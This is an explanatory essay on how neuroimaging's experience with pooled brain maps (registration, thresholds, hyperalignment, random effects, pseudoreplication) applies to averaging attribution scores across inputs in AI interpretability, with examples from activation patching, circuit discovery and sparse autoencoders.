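# What neuroimaging's reproducibility crises teach about pooling attribution maps across inputs

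## How brain maps and attribution maps are made and pooled

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity by recording changes in blood oxygen while a person performs a task. Software turns the recording into a map of where the brain responded. Since the early 1990s, researchers have normally scanned a group and combined the maps to draw a conclusion about people in general, because one person's map is noisy and that person may be unusual.

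Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of it relies on attributions, which are numbers for how much one pixel, one token (a word or piece of a word) or one internal component of the network contributed to the output on a single input. A single case proves little here too, so researchers average attributions over many inputs before making a general claim about the model. The arithmetic is nearly the same as in group brain imaging, but neuroscientists have been pooling maps for much longer and have learned from their own mistakes how claims based on pooled maps go wrong.

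*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that compares neuroimaging with AI interpretability, lists the main episodes in neuroimaging's reproducibility crises. A 2006 paper criticised inferring mental states from active brain regions. In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon, and another paper examined inflated correlations between brain and behaviour. Later papers warned about small samples (2013 and 2022), examined false positives in standard analysis methods (2016), and compared research groups that had all analysed the same dataset (2020).

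### From blood oxygen to a coloured map

fMRI does not record nerve cells firing. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, weakens the scanner's signal once it has given up its oxygen. When a patch of brain works harder, the body sends it more oxygenated blood than it uses, and the signal there rises. The rise is small and late. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, put it at 0.6 to 0.8% of the baseline, with a peak four to six seconds after the neural activity.

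The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels. *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data* (Lindquist, 2008) describes a typical study in which a voxel measures about 3 by 3 by 5 millimetres and one image holds 122,880 voxels, many of which contain only background. The scanner takes 100 to 2,000 images, one roughly every two seconds, so each voxel yields a long series of readings.

Suppose a volunteer taps their fingers for 30 seconds, rests for 30 seconds, and repeats. Software first corrects for head movement and usually blurs the images a little to suppress noise. Then, for each voxel separately, it fits a regression:

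Y = Xβ + ε

Y is the voxel's signal over time. X contains the signal the researcher expects from a voxel that responds to tapping, which is the timetable of tapping and rest, delayed and smoothed to mimic the slow blood response. X also contains nuisance terms such as head movement. The weights β measure how strongly each pattern appears in the real signal, and ε is what remains unexplained. A contrast compares weights, such as tapping against rest or right hand against left. Computing the contrast at every voxel gives one map per person.

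Analysing each voxel independently of its neighbours is still the dominant framework for classical fMRI analysis, according to *Data-driven techniques for translational neuroscience and personalized neuro-health* (2026). Lindquist finds this shortcut somewhat surprising, since real activity spreads over adjacent voxels.

The group stage takes the individual maps as its data. *Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis* (2010) describes this two-step procedure as the most widely used. People's brains differ in size and shape, so before comparing them the software warps each one onto a standard template (registration), after which a given coordinate should refer to the same anatomical place in everyone. At each coordinate there is now one number per person, say 50 numbers for 50 people. In the simplest version of the model that Lindquist sets out, person j's number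 is a group effect plus a personal deviation:

βⱼ = β(group) + εⱼ

To test whether the group effect differs from zero, the researcher starts with the null hypothesis that the average effect at this voxel is exactly zero in the population from which the 50 people came. Even if that were true, the average across 50 particular people would almost never be exactly zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of an average at least as far from zero as the one observed. A small p-value means that the data would be surprising if there were no effect. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure the size of the effect.

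The researcher sets a threshold, by convention often 0.05, and declares the voxel active when the p-value falls below it. If the null hypothesis is true, a voxel that passes is a false positive. At a threshold of 0.05, this happens in one out of twenty tests where the null hypothesis is true. A whole-brain analysis involves many tests. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* (Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues, 2014) gives a count of roughly 50,000 voxels at a resolution of three millimetres. Analysts therefore tighten the threshold to limit either the chance of any false positive or the share of false positives among the voxels that pass.

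Software then colours the voxels that passed the threshold, leaves the rest blank, and lays the colours over an anatomical picture, producing the familiar "blobs" of brain activity. The finished picture does not show which voxels narrowly missed the threshold or how much the 50 people differed from one another.

The procedure can work well. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, applied it to 1,080 young adults who had tapped their fingers, squeezed their toes or moved their tongue on cue. They drew 1,000 random groups of 50 people, tested every voxel in every group, and repeated this with 24 variants of the individual analysis. As a check, they looked at the primary motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement. On average, 20 to 40% of its voxels passed the threshold, and hand movements activated more of it than foot movements, as they expected from earlier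 research. But finger tapping is about as easy a case as fMRI offers, because it produces a strong response in a place neuroscientists already knew.

### From one input to a claim about a model

Attribution methods are many, but two of them cover most of what follows. The simpler one uses gradients. If a network gives an image a score for "wolf", the gradient at a pixel measures how fast that score would change if the pixel's value changed slightly. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, write it as

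S = ∂o/∂X, evaluated at the input X₀

where o is the output of interest and X the image. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value gives the variant known as gradient times input. (Its inventors presented it as an improvement, without strong arguments for why it should be one, as Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues remark.) Laid out in the shape of the image, the numbers form a saliency map. The same survey retells a well-known case of what such maps are for. Researchers deliberately trained a classifier on wolves in snow and huskies without snow, and an attribution method then highlighted the snowy background and not the animal. The natural conclusion is that the model uses snow.

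In the other method, activation patching, the researcher replaces part of the network's internal activity and observes the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the network on the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores its internal activity, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, which it completes with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activity at one layer and one position with the stored value. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the activity at that spot carried information that separates the two prompts, and if nothing changes, the information is somewhere else.

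Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put this in general form. The score of a component e on an input x is the difference between two runs:

S(e, x) = Y(x, with e set to its value under x′) − Y(x, with e left alone)

Here x′ is an altered version of the input, and Y is some measure of the output, such as the network's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. With n inputs, the mean score of the component and the standard error of that mean are

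m(e) = (1/n) × [S(e, x₁) + S(e, x₂) + … + S(e, xₙ)]

SE(e) = s(e) / √n

where s(e) is the standard deviation of the n scores, roughly their typical distance from the mean. The standard error estimates how far the mean would typically move if the researcher drew n fresh inputs from the same source. Dividing m(e) by SE(e) gives the t-statistic, which is the number that the group test in fMRI computes at each voxel, with people in place of inputs.

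Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for the connections inside GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. With 100 inputs, the standard error would then be about 5% of the mean. Exact scores take a lot of compute, so for larger models researchers mostly rely on a fast approximation from gradients. The approximation's standard deviation often exceeded the mean, which would put the standard error above 10% for the same number of inputs. Either error is small enough to tell one connection's mean from zero. But researchers usually go on to rank the connections, and either error may well be too large to rank thousands of them whose means lie close together.

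*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) illustrates the whole process of making and pooling an attribution map. The researchers wanted to know which attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, drive in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They built 50 prompts for each combination of seven concepts (antonyms, for example) and three formats, 1,050 prompts in all. They then corrupted the examples to remove the pattern, so that "hot → cold" became "house → cold". They inserted one head's average activity from intact prompts into each corrupted run and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged these increases over prompts and then over datasets, ranked the heads, and kept the top K, with K ranging from 3 to 100. Most heads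 scored near zero and a few scored high. They conclude that the high-scoring heads causally drive performance on these tasks.

The cut-off in this study depends only on how heads score relative to each other, whereas an fMRI cut-off tests each voxel against a null hypothesis. A top-ten list therefore has ten entries even when no head has any real effect. The ranking alone is not evidence that the leading heads matter, but the lopsided spread of scores is some evidence, and so are further experiments in the study, in which adding those heads' combined activity to new prompts changed the model's answers. Méloux and colleagues observe that researchers seldom report uncertainty estimates when they use such scores to identify a circuit, the set of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour.

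### How far the comparison holds

The two procedures correspond roughly as follows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general comparison, but the row-by-row matching is an inference from the procedures themselves.

| Brain imaging | Interpretability |
|---|---|
| Subject | Input (an image or a prompt) |
| Voxel | Pixel, token position or internal component |
| Brain template | Shared index, such as pixel coordinates or layer and head number |
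| Task contrast, such as tapping against rest | Clean against altered input |
| Group map | Mean attribution over a dataset |
| Threshold on a test statistic | Top K, or a minimum score |

The comparison in the task contrast row is the loosest. An fMRI researcher changes the task and measures activity in the voxel. In activation patching, the researcher changes a component and measures the output, which is closer to stimulating or disabling a piece of brain than to scanning it. A high patching score is therefore stronger evidence than a bright voxel, because it shows that this replacement changed what the network did on these inputs, while a bright voxel shows only that activity there correlated with the task.

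Inputs are also an imperfect counterpart to subjects. Fifty volunteers have fifty different brains, but 1,050 prompts all pass through one set of trained weights, so they resemble 1,050 trials with a single volunteer. The mean of their attribution maps can support a claim about that network. For a claim about networks in general, the counterpart of a subject would be a separately trained model.

A scanner reading also mixes the brain's response with noise from scanner drift, heartbeat, breathing and head movement. Researchers are still studying how blood oxygen relates to brain activity. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, reported that the two can move in opposite directions, but how often they do is disputed because estimates of oxygen use vary widely between people. In a network, the researcher can read activity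 directly and repeat a run exactly, so an exact patching score for a given input and alteration is a fixed number. When such scores vary across inputs, as they did in GPT-2 small, the component really does matter more on some inputs than on others. In fMRI, differences between people combine real variation with measurement error, and researchers have to work to separate the two.

Open access to the system brings other advantages. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can intervene on a network however they like and can build null models. For example, they can analyse a copy of the same architecture with random weights to see what results the method produces when there is nothing to find. Neuroscientists cannot obtain a human brain that lacks one function and is otherwise normal.

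Inputs are also easier to get than volunteers. Lindquist gives 10 to 40 people as the usual size of an fMRI study, while 1,050 prompts is a modest number for a language model. Quadrupling the number of inputs halves the standard error. But exact scores for every connection require two runs per connection per input, which is why Méloux and colleagues computed them only for GPT-2 small. With enough inputs, almost any average score that is not exactly zero will pass a significance test against zero, however little the component matters, so the size of the score deserves more attention than its p-value.

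The hardest difference to deal with is the population. A brain study samples, well or badly, from people who exist whether or not anyone scans them, but a researcher creates a population of prompts by writing a template or picking a dataset. Opiełka and colleagues averaged over three prompt formats, where earlier work had used only open-ended questions in English. The two averages estimate different quantities, so more data would not make them agree. The choice of altered input matters in the same way, because Méloux and colleagues define the true mean over pairs of an input and its altered version. A standard error measures only sampling variation within the population the researcher declared, and it assumes that the draws are independent. If the claim is about concepts in general, fifty antonym prompts in one format are not independent draws, and treating them as if they were makes the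 standard error too small.

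## Putting maps into a common space

To average maps, a researcher needs a rule for matching the numbers in one map to those in the next. Neuroscientists match them by their coordinates in a standard brain, and interpretability researchers mostly use an existing index, such as pixel coordinates. In both fields, the average is meaningful only if the same coordinate or index refers to the same thing in every map, and neuroscientists have measured how often it doesn't.

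### Warping brains onto a template

In 1988 Jean Talairach and Pierre Tournoux published an atlas of one woman's brain, with a coordinate system for locating points in any other brain. The origin is the anterior commissure, a small bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain and is easy to find on a scan. The x-axis runs from left to right, y from back to front and z from bottom to top, so (−56, −44, 2) is a point 56 millimetres to the left of the origin, 44 behind it and 2 above it. A single brain is a poor standard for others, so the Montreal Neurological Institute (MNI) later averaged scans of many people into templates, which most laboratories now use.

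Software fits a new brain to the template in two stages. The linear stage moves, turns, stretches and skews the whole brain at once, so that a point at position p goes to

p′ = Ap + b

where A is a 3 by 3 matrix and b is a shift, twelve numbers in all. This corrects the size and tilt of the head but cannot move one fold of the brain relative to the next. The nonlinear stage can:

p″ = p′ + u(p′)

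Here u is a displacement that varies smoothly from place to place. The software searches for the u that makes the person's anatomical scan look as much as possible like the template, with a penalty on abrupt changes in u, and then applies the same warp to the activation map. Because it compares only anatomy, it doesn't check whether two matched points have the same function.

The software must also interpolate the warped map onto a new grid of voxels, and even the choice of voxel size affects the results. In *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) analysed scans of 47 resting people as if they had been performing a task, and repeated the analysis with different voxel sizes. A finer grid adds no information, yet the p-values fell steadily as the voxels shrank. For one cluster of voxels per person, the p-value fell on average to less than half its original value.

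After the best available warp, matching folds can still lie some millimetres apart. The usual remedy is to blur each map before averaging, so that activity at slightly different addresses overlaps. A Gaussian filter spreads each point's value over its surroundings with the weight

w(d) = 2^(−4d²/F²)

at distance d, where F is the width of the blurred spot at half its height. Suppose two people's active spots lie 8 millimetres apart, and treat each spot as a single point. With F = 4 millimetres, the average still has two distinct peaks, and the point midway between them reaches an eighth of the height at the two true locations. With F = 8, the midpoint reaches 94% of that height. The average then shows one continuous patch, and its middle was active in nobody. Both widths are in ordinary use. (Blurring also makes chance clusters larger.)

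### When the same address does different things

*New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language* (Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues, 2010) measured how well the MNI template lines up language areas across people. The researchers scanned 25 people as they read sentences and, for comparison, strings of pronounceable nonwords. Subtracting the response to nonwords leaves the areas that respond to the meaning of words and sentences. Every person's map showed plenty of activity, in roughly similar places. The researchers then warped the maps onto the template and counted how many people had a significant response at each voxel. The highest count was 18 out of 25, and only two voxels reached it.

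Some of the missing seven may have had a response too weak to pass the threshold. A second comparison addresses this. Within each language area, the researchers correlated maps from the odd-numbered runs of the scan with maps from the even-numbered runs. The correlation averaged 0.52 when both maps came from the same person and 0.10 when they came from two different people. Individual maps were therefore fairly repeatable, and noise alone cannot explain why maps differed between people.

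A group average can miss a region if its location varies slightly from person to person. It can also blend neighbouring regions. If an area that responds only to language sits next to one that responds to any difficult task, and the border between them varies across people, the average near the border will show a response to both, although no single person's tissue there responds to both. Fedorenko and colleagues suspected that this was one reason why group studies kept finding language areas that seemed to handle many other tasks as well, even though patients with brain damage can lose very specific language abilities.

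### Finding the region in each person

A functional localizer is a short scan used only to find a region in each person by its response. Language activity is spread over much of the brain, which makes it hard to tell which patch in one person corresponds to which patch in another. Researchers have also applied localizers to language models.

Fedorenko and colleagues solved this by using the group map as a rough guide. They overlaid the 25 individual maps and used an algorithm to divide the resulting overlap map into 180 pieces, each grown outwards from a local peak. They kept the 16 pieces in which at least 20 people had some activity. Within each piece, they defined each person's region as that person's active voxels. This still relies on the template, but a region only has to fall somewhere within a generous area. In the left inferior frontal gyrus, a part of the frontal lobe long associated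 with language, a person's region filled about 15% of the piece on average.

The researchers left one run of each scan out of this procedure and measured the regions' responses in that run. They also tested 12 new people, who both read the sentences and listened to them, since an area that deals with meaning should respond either way. Thirteen of the 16 regions held up, three of them with a borderline result on one check. These regions were more selective for language than those a standard group analysis found in the same data, but the full set of 16 contained only half of the average person's active voxels.

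Localizers have since become quicker. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (2026) uses areas drawn from 220 other people and selects the 10% of voxels in each area that respond most strongly in the person being scanned. This rule returns voxels whether or not the person has a language region there, as a top-ten list of attention heads would, so the check on separate data is essential.

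### Aligning people by their responses

A localizer finds whole regions. In *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011) used a method called hyperalignment to line up the fine pattern of activity inside a region across people. They scanned 21 people watching the film *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and took 1,000 voxels per person, 500 on each side, from the ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that responds to faces and objects.

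At any moment, the activity of 500 voxels is a list of 500 numbers, which is a point in a space with 500 dimensions. Over the course of the film, the point traces a path. Everyone saw the same film, so the paths should have a similar shape, but the axes differ, because one person's voxel 37 need not behave like another person's voxel 37. Let Xⱼ be the data of person j, with a row for each time point and a column for each voxel. Hyperalignment looks for the rotation Rⱼ (reflections are allowed too) that minimises

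‖XⱼRⱼ − M‖²

where M is a reference path. The reference is at first a single person's path. The algorithm rotates a second person's path to match it, averages the two, rotates a third to match the average, and continues until everyone is included. It then repeats the round with the group average as the reference. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so two scenes that produced similar activity in someone's brain before the alignment still do so afterwards.

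As a test, the researchers took one person's responses to 18 seconds of film and checked whether they were closer to the other people's average response to the same 18 seconds than to the average response to any of over 1,000 other stretches. They also showed people still pictures and trained a classifier on some people's responses to recognise what another person was looking at.

| What the classifier had to identify | Chance | Aligned by anatomy | Hyperaligned | Trained on the same person |
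|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment of the film | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | not possible |
| Seven kinds of face and object | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Six animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

Anatomical alignment does far better than chance, so the template preserves information, but it loses a good deal of detail that hyperalignment recovers. For the still pictures, other people's hyperaligned data were as useful as the person's own.

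The new space has two drawbacks. Its axes are weighted mixtures of voxels, so a result there has no single location, although researchers can project each axis back onto each person's brain. The space also depends on what people were looking at when researchers fitted it. When Haxby and colleagues fitted the alignment to the still pictures, it worked for those pictures but not for the film.

The alignment is also flexible enough to create agreement by itself. A rotation in 500 dimensions has 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 free parameters, for each person and each side of the brain. It can turn any single pattern of noise to point in exactly the same direction as any other. If researchers fit the alignment and measure the similarity between people on the same data, some of the similarity will come from the fitting. Haxby and colleagues therefore fitted the rotations on one half of the film and identified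 segments from the other half. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* used three of four runs for fitting and the remaining run for evaluation. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* (2026) used fitting data from a separate session, in which people watched about an hour of the same Indiana Jones film.

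### Pixel coordinates as a common space

Much of this trouble disappears inside a single network. The fifth attention head in layer 3 is the same physical part of the network for every prompt, so researchers can average its scores without warping anything first. *Hyperalignment*, a later account of the method, mentions that researchers can also apply it to artificial neural networks, and the obvious use would be to compare networks trained separately. Even within one network, though, many attribution maps assign scores to parts of the input, and the same pixel coordinate can show different things in different images.

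Pixel averages make sense when the images are already aligned. Frontal chest X-rays are nearly aligned, since they show the same organs in much the same place. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used such an average while investigating whether networks that detect pneumonia rely on shortcuts. Their 158,323 X-rays came from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai but only about 1% of the others, so a network could score well by recognising the hospital. Ranking the images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

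The researchers trained a network to name the hospital system an X-ray came from, and it recognised 99.95% of the NIH images. To find out how, they divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into a 7 by 7 grid, calculated how strongly each cell indicated the NIH, and averaged the grids. The corners stood out in the average, and maps of single images showed that this was because the network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place near the corner of the picture to mark left and right.

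Pooling worked here because the token usually sits in a similar place. But the average showed only where to look, and identifying the token required examining individual images. The average could also have wrongly suggested that only the corners mattered. In a typical image, about 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so Zech and colleagues concluded that the network did not need the token. Because all 100 images came from one hospital system, the map describes how the network recognises the NIH and may not apply to Mount Sinai.

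Ordinary photographs have no standard pose. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs from the pixels that show the dog, which is on the left in 50 images and on the right in another 50. In each image, the side with the dog has an attribution of 1 and the other side has 0. The model relies entirely on one side of each image, but the averaged map gives both sides 0.5, which wrongly suggests that the model relies a little on both.

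A significance test will not detect the mistake. The standard deviation on each side is about 0.5, so with 100 images the standard error is 0.05 and both sides pass easily, with a t-statistic of 10. Blurring makes the map worse, because a wide enough filter moves the peak to the middle of the picture, where no dog appears. If the dog can stand in any of ten places, each place averages only 0.1, and a logo that always appears in the same corner with an attribution of 0.2 becomes the brightest spot on the map.

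### Pooling by the name of the part

One possible solution is to group similar maps before averaging them, but *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) points out that this tends to sort the maps by position. If a model relies on a watermark that can appear in any corner, the method will likely produce a separate group for each corner, with nothing to show that the groups all concern the same object.

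They replace coordinates with names. A segmentation model outlines the parts of each image, such as eyes, mane or watermark, and the attribution of a part is the average over its pixels:

a(k) = (1/N(k)) × Σ A(x, y)

where A(x, y) is the saliency of a pixel, the sum covers the pixels in part k, and N(k) is the number of those pixels. Each image yields a table of names and scores, and the researcher averages the tables.

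Not every image contains every part, so Hinns and Martens distinguish between relative and absolute averages. The relative average uses only the images in which the part appears. The absolute average uses all the images and enters a zero where the part is missing. Suppose that in 100 images, a watermark appears 20 times with a score of 10, and eyes appear 95 times with a score of 4. The relative averages are 10 for the watermark and 4 for the eyes. The absolute averages are 2 and 3.8, which reverses the order. The relative average is better for finding a rare shortcut, and the absolute average is better for describing what the model mostly relies on. However, the absolute average also enters a zero when the segmentation model misses a part that is present. Hinns and Martens therefore report both averages, along with the number of images in which each part appeared.

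They tested the method on networks that told horses from zebras, after stamping a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra training images. Once 15% of the zebras carried a watermark, it ranked clearly among the most influential parts. Accuracy was much less sensitive to the problem, differing little between clean and watermarked test images until more than 25% of the training zebras were marked. This is good evidence that pooling by name can find an object that moves around. It is weaker evidence that the method would discover a shortcut nobody suspected, because the common space includes only named parts, and the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of twelve to look for.

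Maps can also be in different units. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, studied networks that diagnose skin lesions from photographs, some of which show ink that doctors had used to mark a biopsy. They averaged the saliency of the ink pixels, first within each image and then across images. They note that saliency methods are designed to compare pixels within one image, and nothing guarantees that a score of 3 means the same in the next image. Some methods satisfy a condition called completeness, under which the scores in an image add up to the model's confidence in its answer, which puts images on a common scale. For other methods, the researcher has to normalise the scores or use ranks. Completeness was not enough for comparing different models, because their saliency scores had different distributions even when their confidence was distributed similarly.

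Pfau and colleagues also checked whether the pooled score was related to the model's mistakes. For most diagnoses, accuracy fell as they included images with more saliency on the ink. For melanoma and one other diagnosis, accuracy rose, as it would if the model treated ink as a sign of those two conditions. When they trained a network on data in which ink was equally common for every diagnosis, the differences in ink saliency between diagnoses shrank, but not by a statistically significant amount. Hinns and Martens add that a score for one part is hard to interpret alone, but becomes informative when compared with another part's score or the same part's score in another model.

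### Token positions in prompts

Just as a dog can be on the left of one image and the right of another, words that play the same role can appear at different positions in different prompts. Researchers often build prompts from a template such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", changing only the noun and the dates. If every prompt has the same number of tokens, each position always plays the same role, and averaging by position is safe. Most text doesn't line up this way. Automatic methods for finding circuits have commonly avoided the problem by scoring each edge (a connection between two components) as the sum of its scores over all positions in the prompt.

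Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors that follow from summing an edge's scores across positions. Scores with opposite signs cancel, so an edge with +8 at one position and −7 at another appears to contribute almost nothing. An edge with a small score at many positions can also outrank one that is decisive at a single position. They measured both effects in GPT-2 small, using prompts in which the model must work out who receives a drink from whom. The list of the top 1% of edges changed by 17.1% when signs could cancel across positions, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of prompts changed. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position instead of their total changed the list by 17.5%.

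Their remedy is to score each edge separately at each position. On the prompts about years, this produced circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges and similar faithfulness, meaning that the circuit alone reproduced the full model's behaviour about as well.

For prompts of varying length, the researchers define a schema that divides every prompt into spans with the same roles in the same order. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both fill the span "subject". The method adds up an edge's scores within each span, then averages the sums over prompts. A schema does for prompts roughly what a template does for brains (the comparison is an inference), and it raises a similar question about how fine the divisions should be. For the prompts about years, people put the first two digits of the starting year in one span and the last two in another. A language model asked to write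 a schema put all four digits together, and small circuits based on its schema were less faithful. When the researchers also told it which tokens mattered most to the network under study, it separated the digits as people had. As with hyperalignment, using information about responses produced a better division than using appearance alone.

No standard schema exists, and the best one may depend on the network. Haklay and colleagues found that a schema designed by people for GPT-2 small did slightly worse on the larger Llama-3-8B than schemas a language model had written. Schemas also require every input to contain the same spans in the same order, which excludes much ordinary writing.

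### Features from different dictionaries

Attention heads have fixed locations in a model, but researchers also attribute outputs to units they construct, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, stands for one recognisable concept. Within one dictionary, feature 4,012 is the same direction for every input. But if researchers train a second SAE on the same activity, its feature 4,012 will generally be unrelated to the first SAE's, and the second dictionary may not contain an equivalent feature at all.

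Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the random starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, appearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, appearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to around 8%.

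The unstable features matter less than one might expect from their number. They tend to respond to rare fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them did little harm to the SAE's reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions. As a group, they still occupy much the same region of the activity space in every run, so they are not pure noise, but each run divides that region differently. An analyst who pools attributions over the whole region may therefore get a repeatable result even though single features do not give one. This resembles the situation before hyperalignment, in which people shared a space but not its axes, though that parallel is again an inference.

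As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting features were stable, yet automatically written explanations of the features could still score well. A high-scoring explanation is therefore poor evidence that a feature would reappear in another SAE's dictionary.

The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. It paired features one to one and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that writes it back. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of features matched after 5 million tokens and 28.9% after 50 million. By then the SAEs often reconstructed the network's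 activity nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction does not show that two dictionaries contain the same features. These percentages are not comparable with those from the 96 runs, because this test is stricter and the two dictionaries it compares were trained on different amounts of data.

A one-to-one matching algorithm finds a partner for every feature, even when the fit is poor. Ghosh and colleagues show a pair, with a similarity of around 0.5, in which the feature from the smaller-sample dictionary responded to medical topics and its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. Anyone who averages attributions over matched features should first set a minimum similarity and report how many features fell below it.

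## What a group average does and does not claim

Once the maps line up, averaging them is easy, but people can take the same average as evidence for very different claims. A researcher who reports that an attention head has a mean attribution of 0.1 over 100 prompts might mean any of these:

1. The head mattered, on average, in these 100 prompts.
2. The head's mean effect differs from zero in the population from which the prompts came.
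3. The head matters in most prompts in that population.
4. The model uses the same mechanism for every prompt in that population, and the head is part of it.

A mean and its standard error bear directly on only the first two. The table shows why, with invented scores for three heads.

| Scores over 100 prompts | Mean | t-statistic | Prompts in which the head matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 in half of them, 0.15 in the other half | 0.1 | 19.9 | 100 |
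| 1 in ten of them, 0 in the rest | 0.1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| +1 in half of them, −1 in the other half | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The heads in the top two rows have the same mean, and both easily pass a significance test, but one has no effect on 90 of the 100 prompts. The head in the bottom row has a large effect on every prompt but would not appear on the map.

### Fixed effects and random effects

A group average in fMRI is uncertain for two reasons. Each person's measurement is noisy, and people really do respond differently. Let σ₁² be the variance of the measurement error and σ₂² the variance of the true effect from person to person. With N people, there are two candidates for the standard error of the average:

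fixed effects: σ₁ / √N

random effects: √(σ₁² + σ₂²) / √N

A fixed-effects analysis leaves out the differences between people, so its result applies only to the people who were scanned. A random-effects analysis treats those people as a random sample from a population and counts the differences between them as a source of error, so its result extends to that population.

Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, illustrate the model with a measurement error of 1, a spread between people of 4 and a population mean of 1. They show three people with true effects of −5, 1 and 8. If a study of 16 such people found an average of exactly 1, the fixed-effects standard error would be 1/4 = 0.25, putting the average four standard errors from zero. The random-effects standard error would be 4.12/4 = 1.03, putting the average less than one standard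 error from zero. The study would therefore give strong evidence that the average effect is positive among these 16 people, but almost no evidence that it is positive in the wider population.

Scanning each person for longer would barely change this. Longer scans reduce σ₁, but even perfect measurements would leave a random-effects standard error of 4/4 = 1, which only scanning more people can reduce.

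The usual two-step procedure tests one number per person. It is a random-effects analysis because the spread of those numbers reflects variation both within and between people. Friston, Stephan and colleagues, in *Mixed-effects and fMRI studies*, trace it to a 1998 paper by Holmes and Friston. The procedure makes significant results harder to get than a fixed-effects analysis does, but it supports conclusions about people who were not scanned, which most fMRI researchers want to draw.

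Exact patching scores have no measurement error, so σ₁ is zero and the average over these 100 prompts needs no test. Dividing that average by its standard error across prompts is already a random-effects test, with prompts as the sample. Whether the test supports a claim about other prompts depends on how the researcher obtained these 100.

### What counts as one observation

Both formulas divide by √N, so a researcher who counts too many observations will get a standard error that is too small. A common way to make this mistake is pseudoreplication, which means treating measurements as independent when they are not, for example because several come from the same animal. Lazic (2010) examined it in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*.

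In one example, a researcher draws two rats from a population with a mean of 50 and measures each rat ten times. Both rats happen to score low. If the researcher treats the 20 values as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the population mean runs from 32.9 to 40.2, and the p-value for a mean of 50 is below one in a million. The correct analysis averages each rat's ten values first and uses only the two averages. The interval then runs from −46.3 to 119.4, and the p-value is 0.287. Measuring the same two rats more often would narrow the incorrect interval further but add no information about other rats.

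Lazic went through one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found the mistake in 12% of the papers. He suspected it in another 36%, which gave too little detail for him to be sure.

The severity depends on how similar the measurements from one rat are, compared with measurements from different rats. The intraclass correlation expresses this as a number from 0 to 1:

ρ = (variance between rats) / (variance between rats + variance within rats)

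In the example, the correlation is 83.3 / (83.3 + 16.6) = 0.83. Much lower correlations can still inflate the false positive rate. Lazic gives the case of two groups with ten observations each and a correlation of 0.30, where a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 37%.

Psychologists face a related problem with their stimuli. Suppose a study shows the same 20 faces to 50 people. If the analysis treats the people as a sample but the faces as fixed, its result generalises to new people looking at those 20 faces. It may not hold for other faces, because something peculiar to these 20 could have produced it. Herbert Clark raised this problem for research on language in 1973, and Jacob Westfall, Thomas Nichols and Tal Yarkoni raised it for fMRI in 2016. A study of a single neural network has no participants, so its inputs are the only sample.

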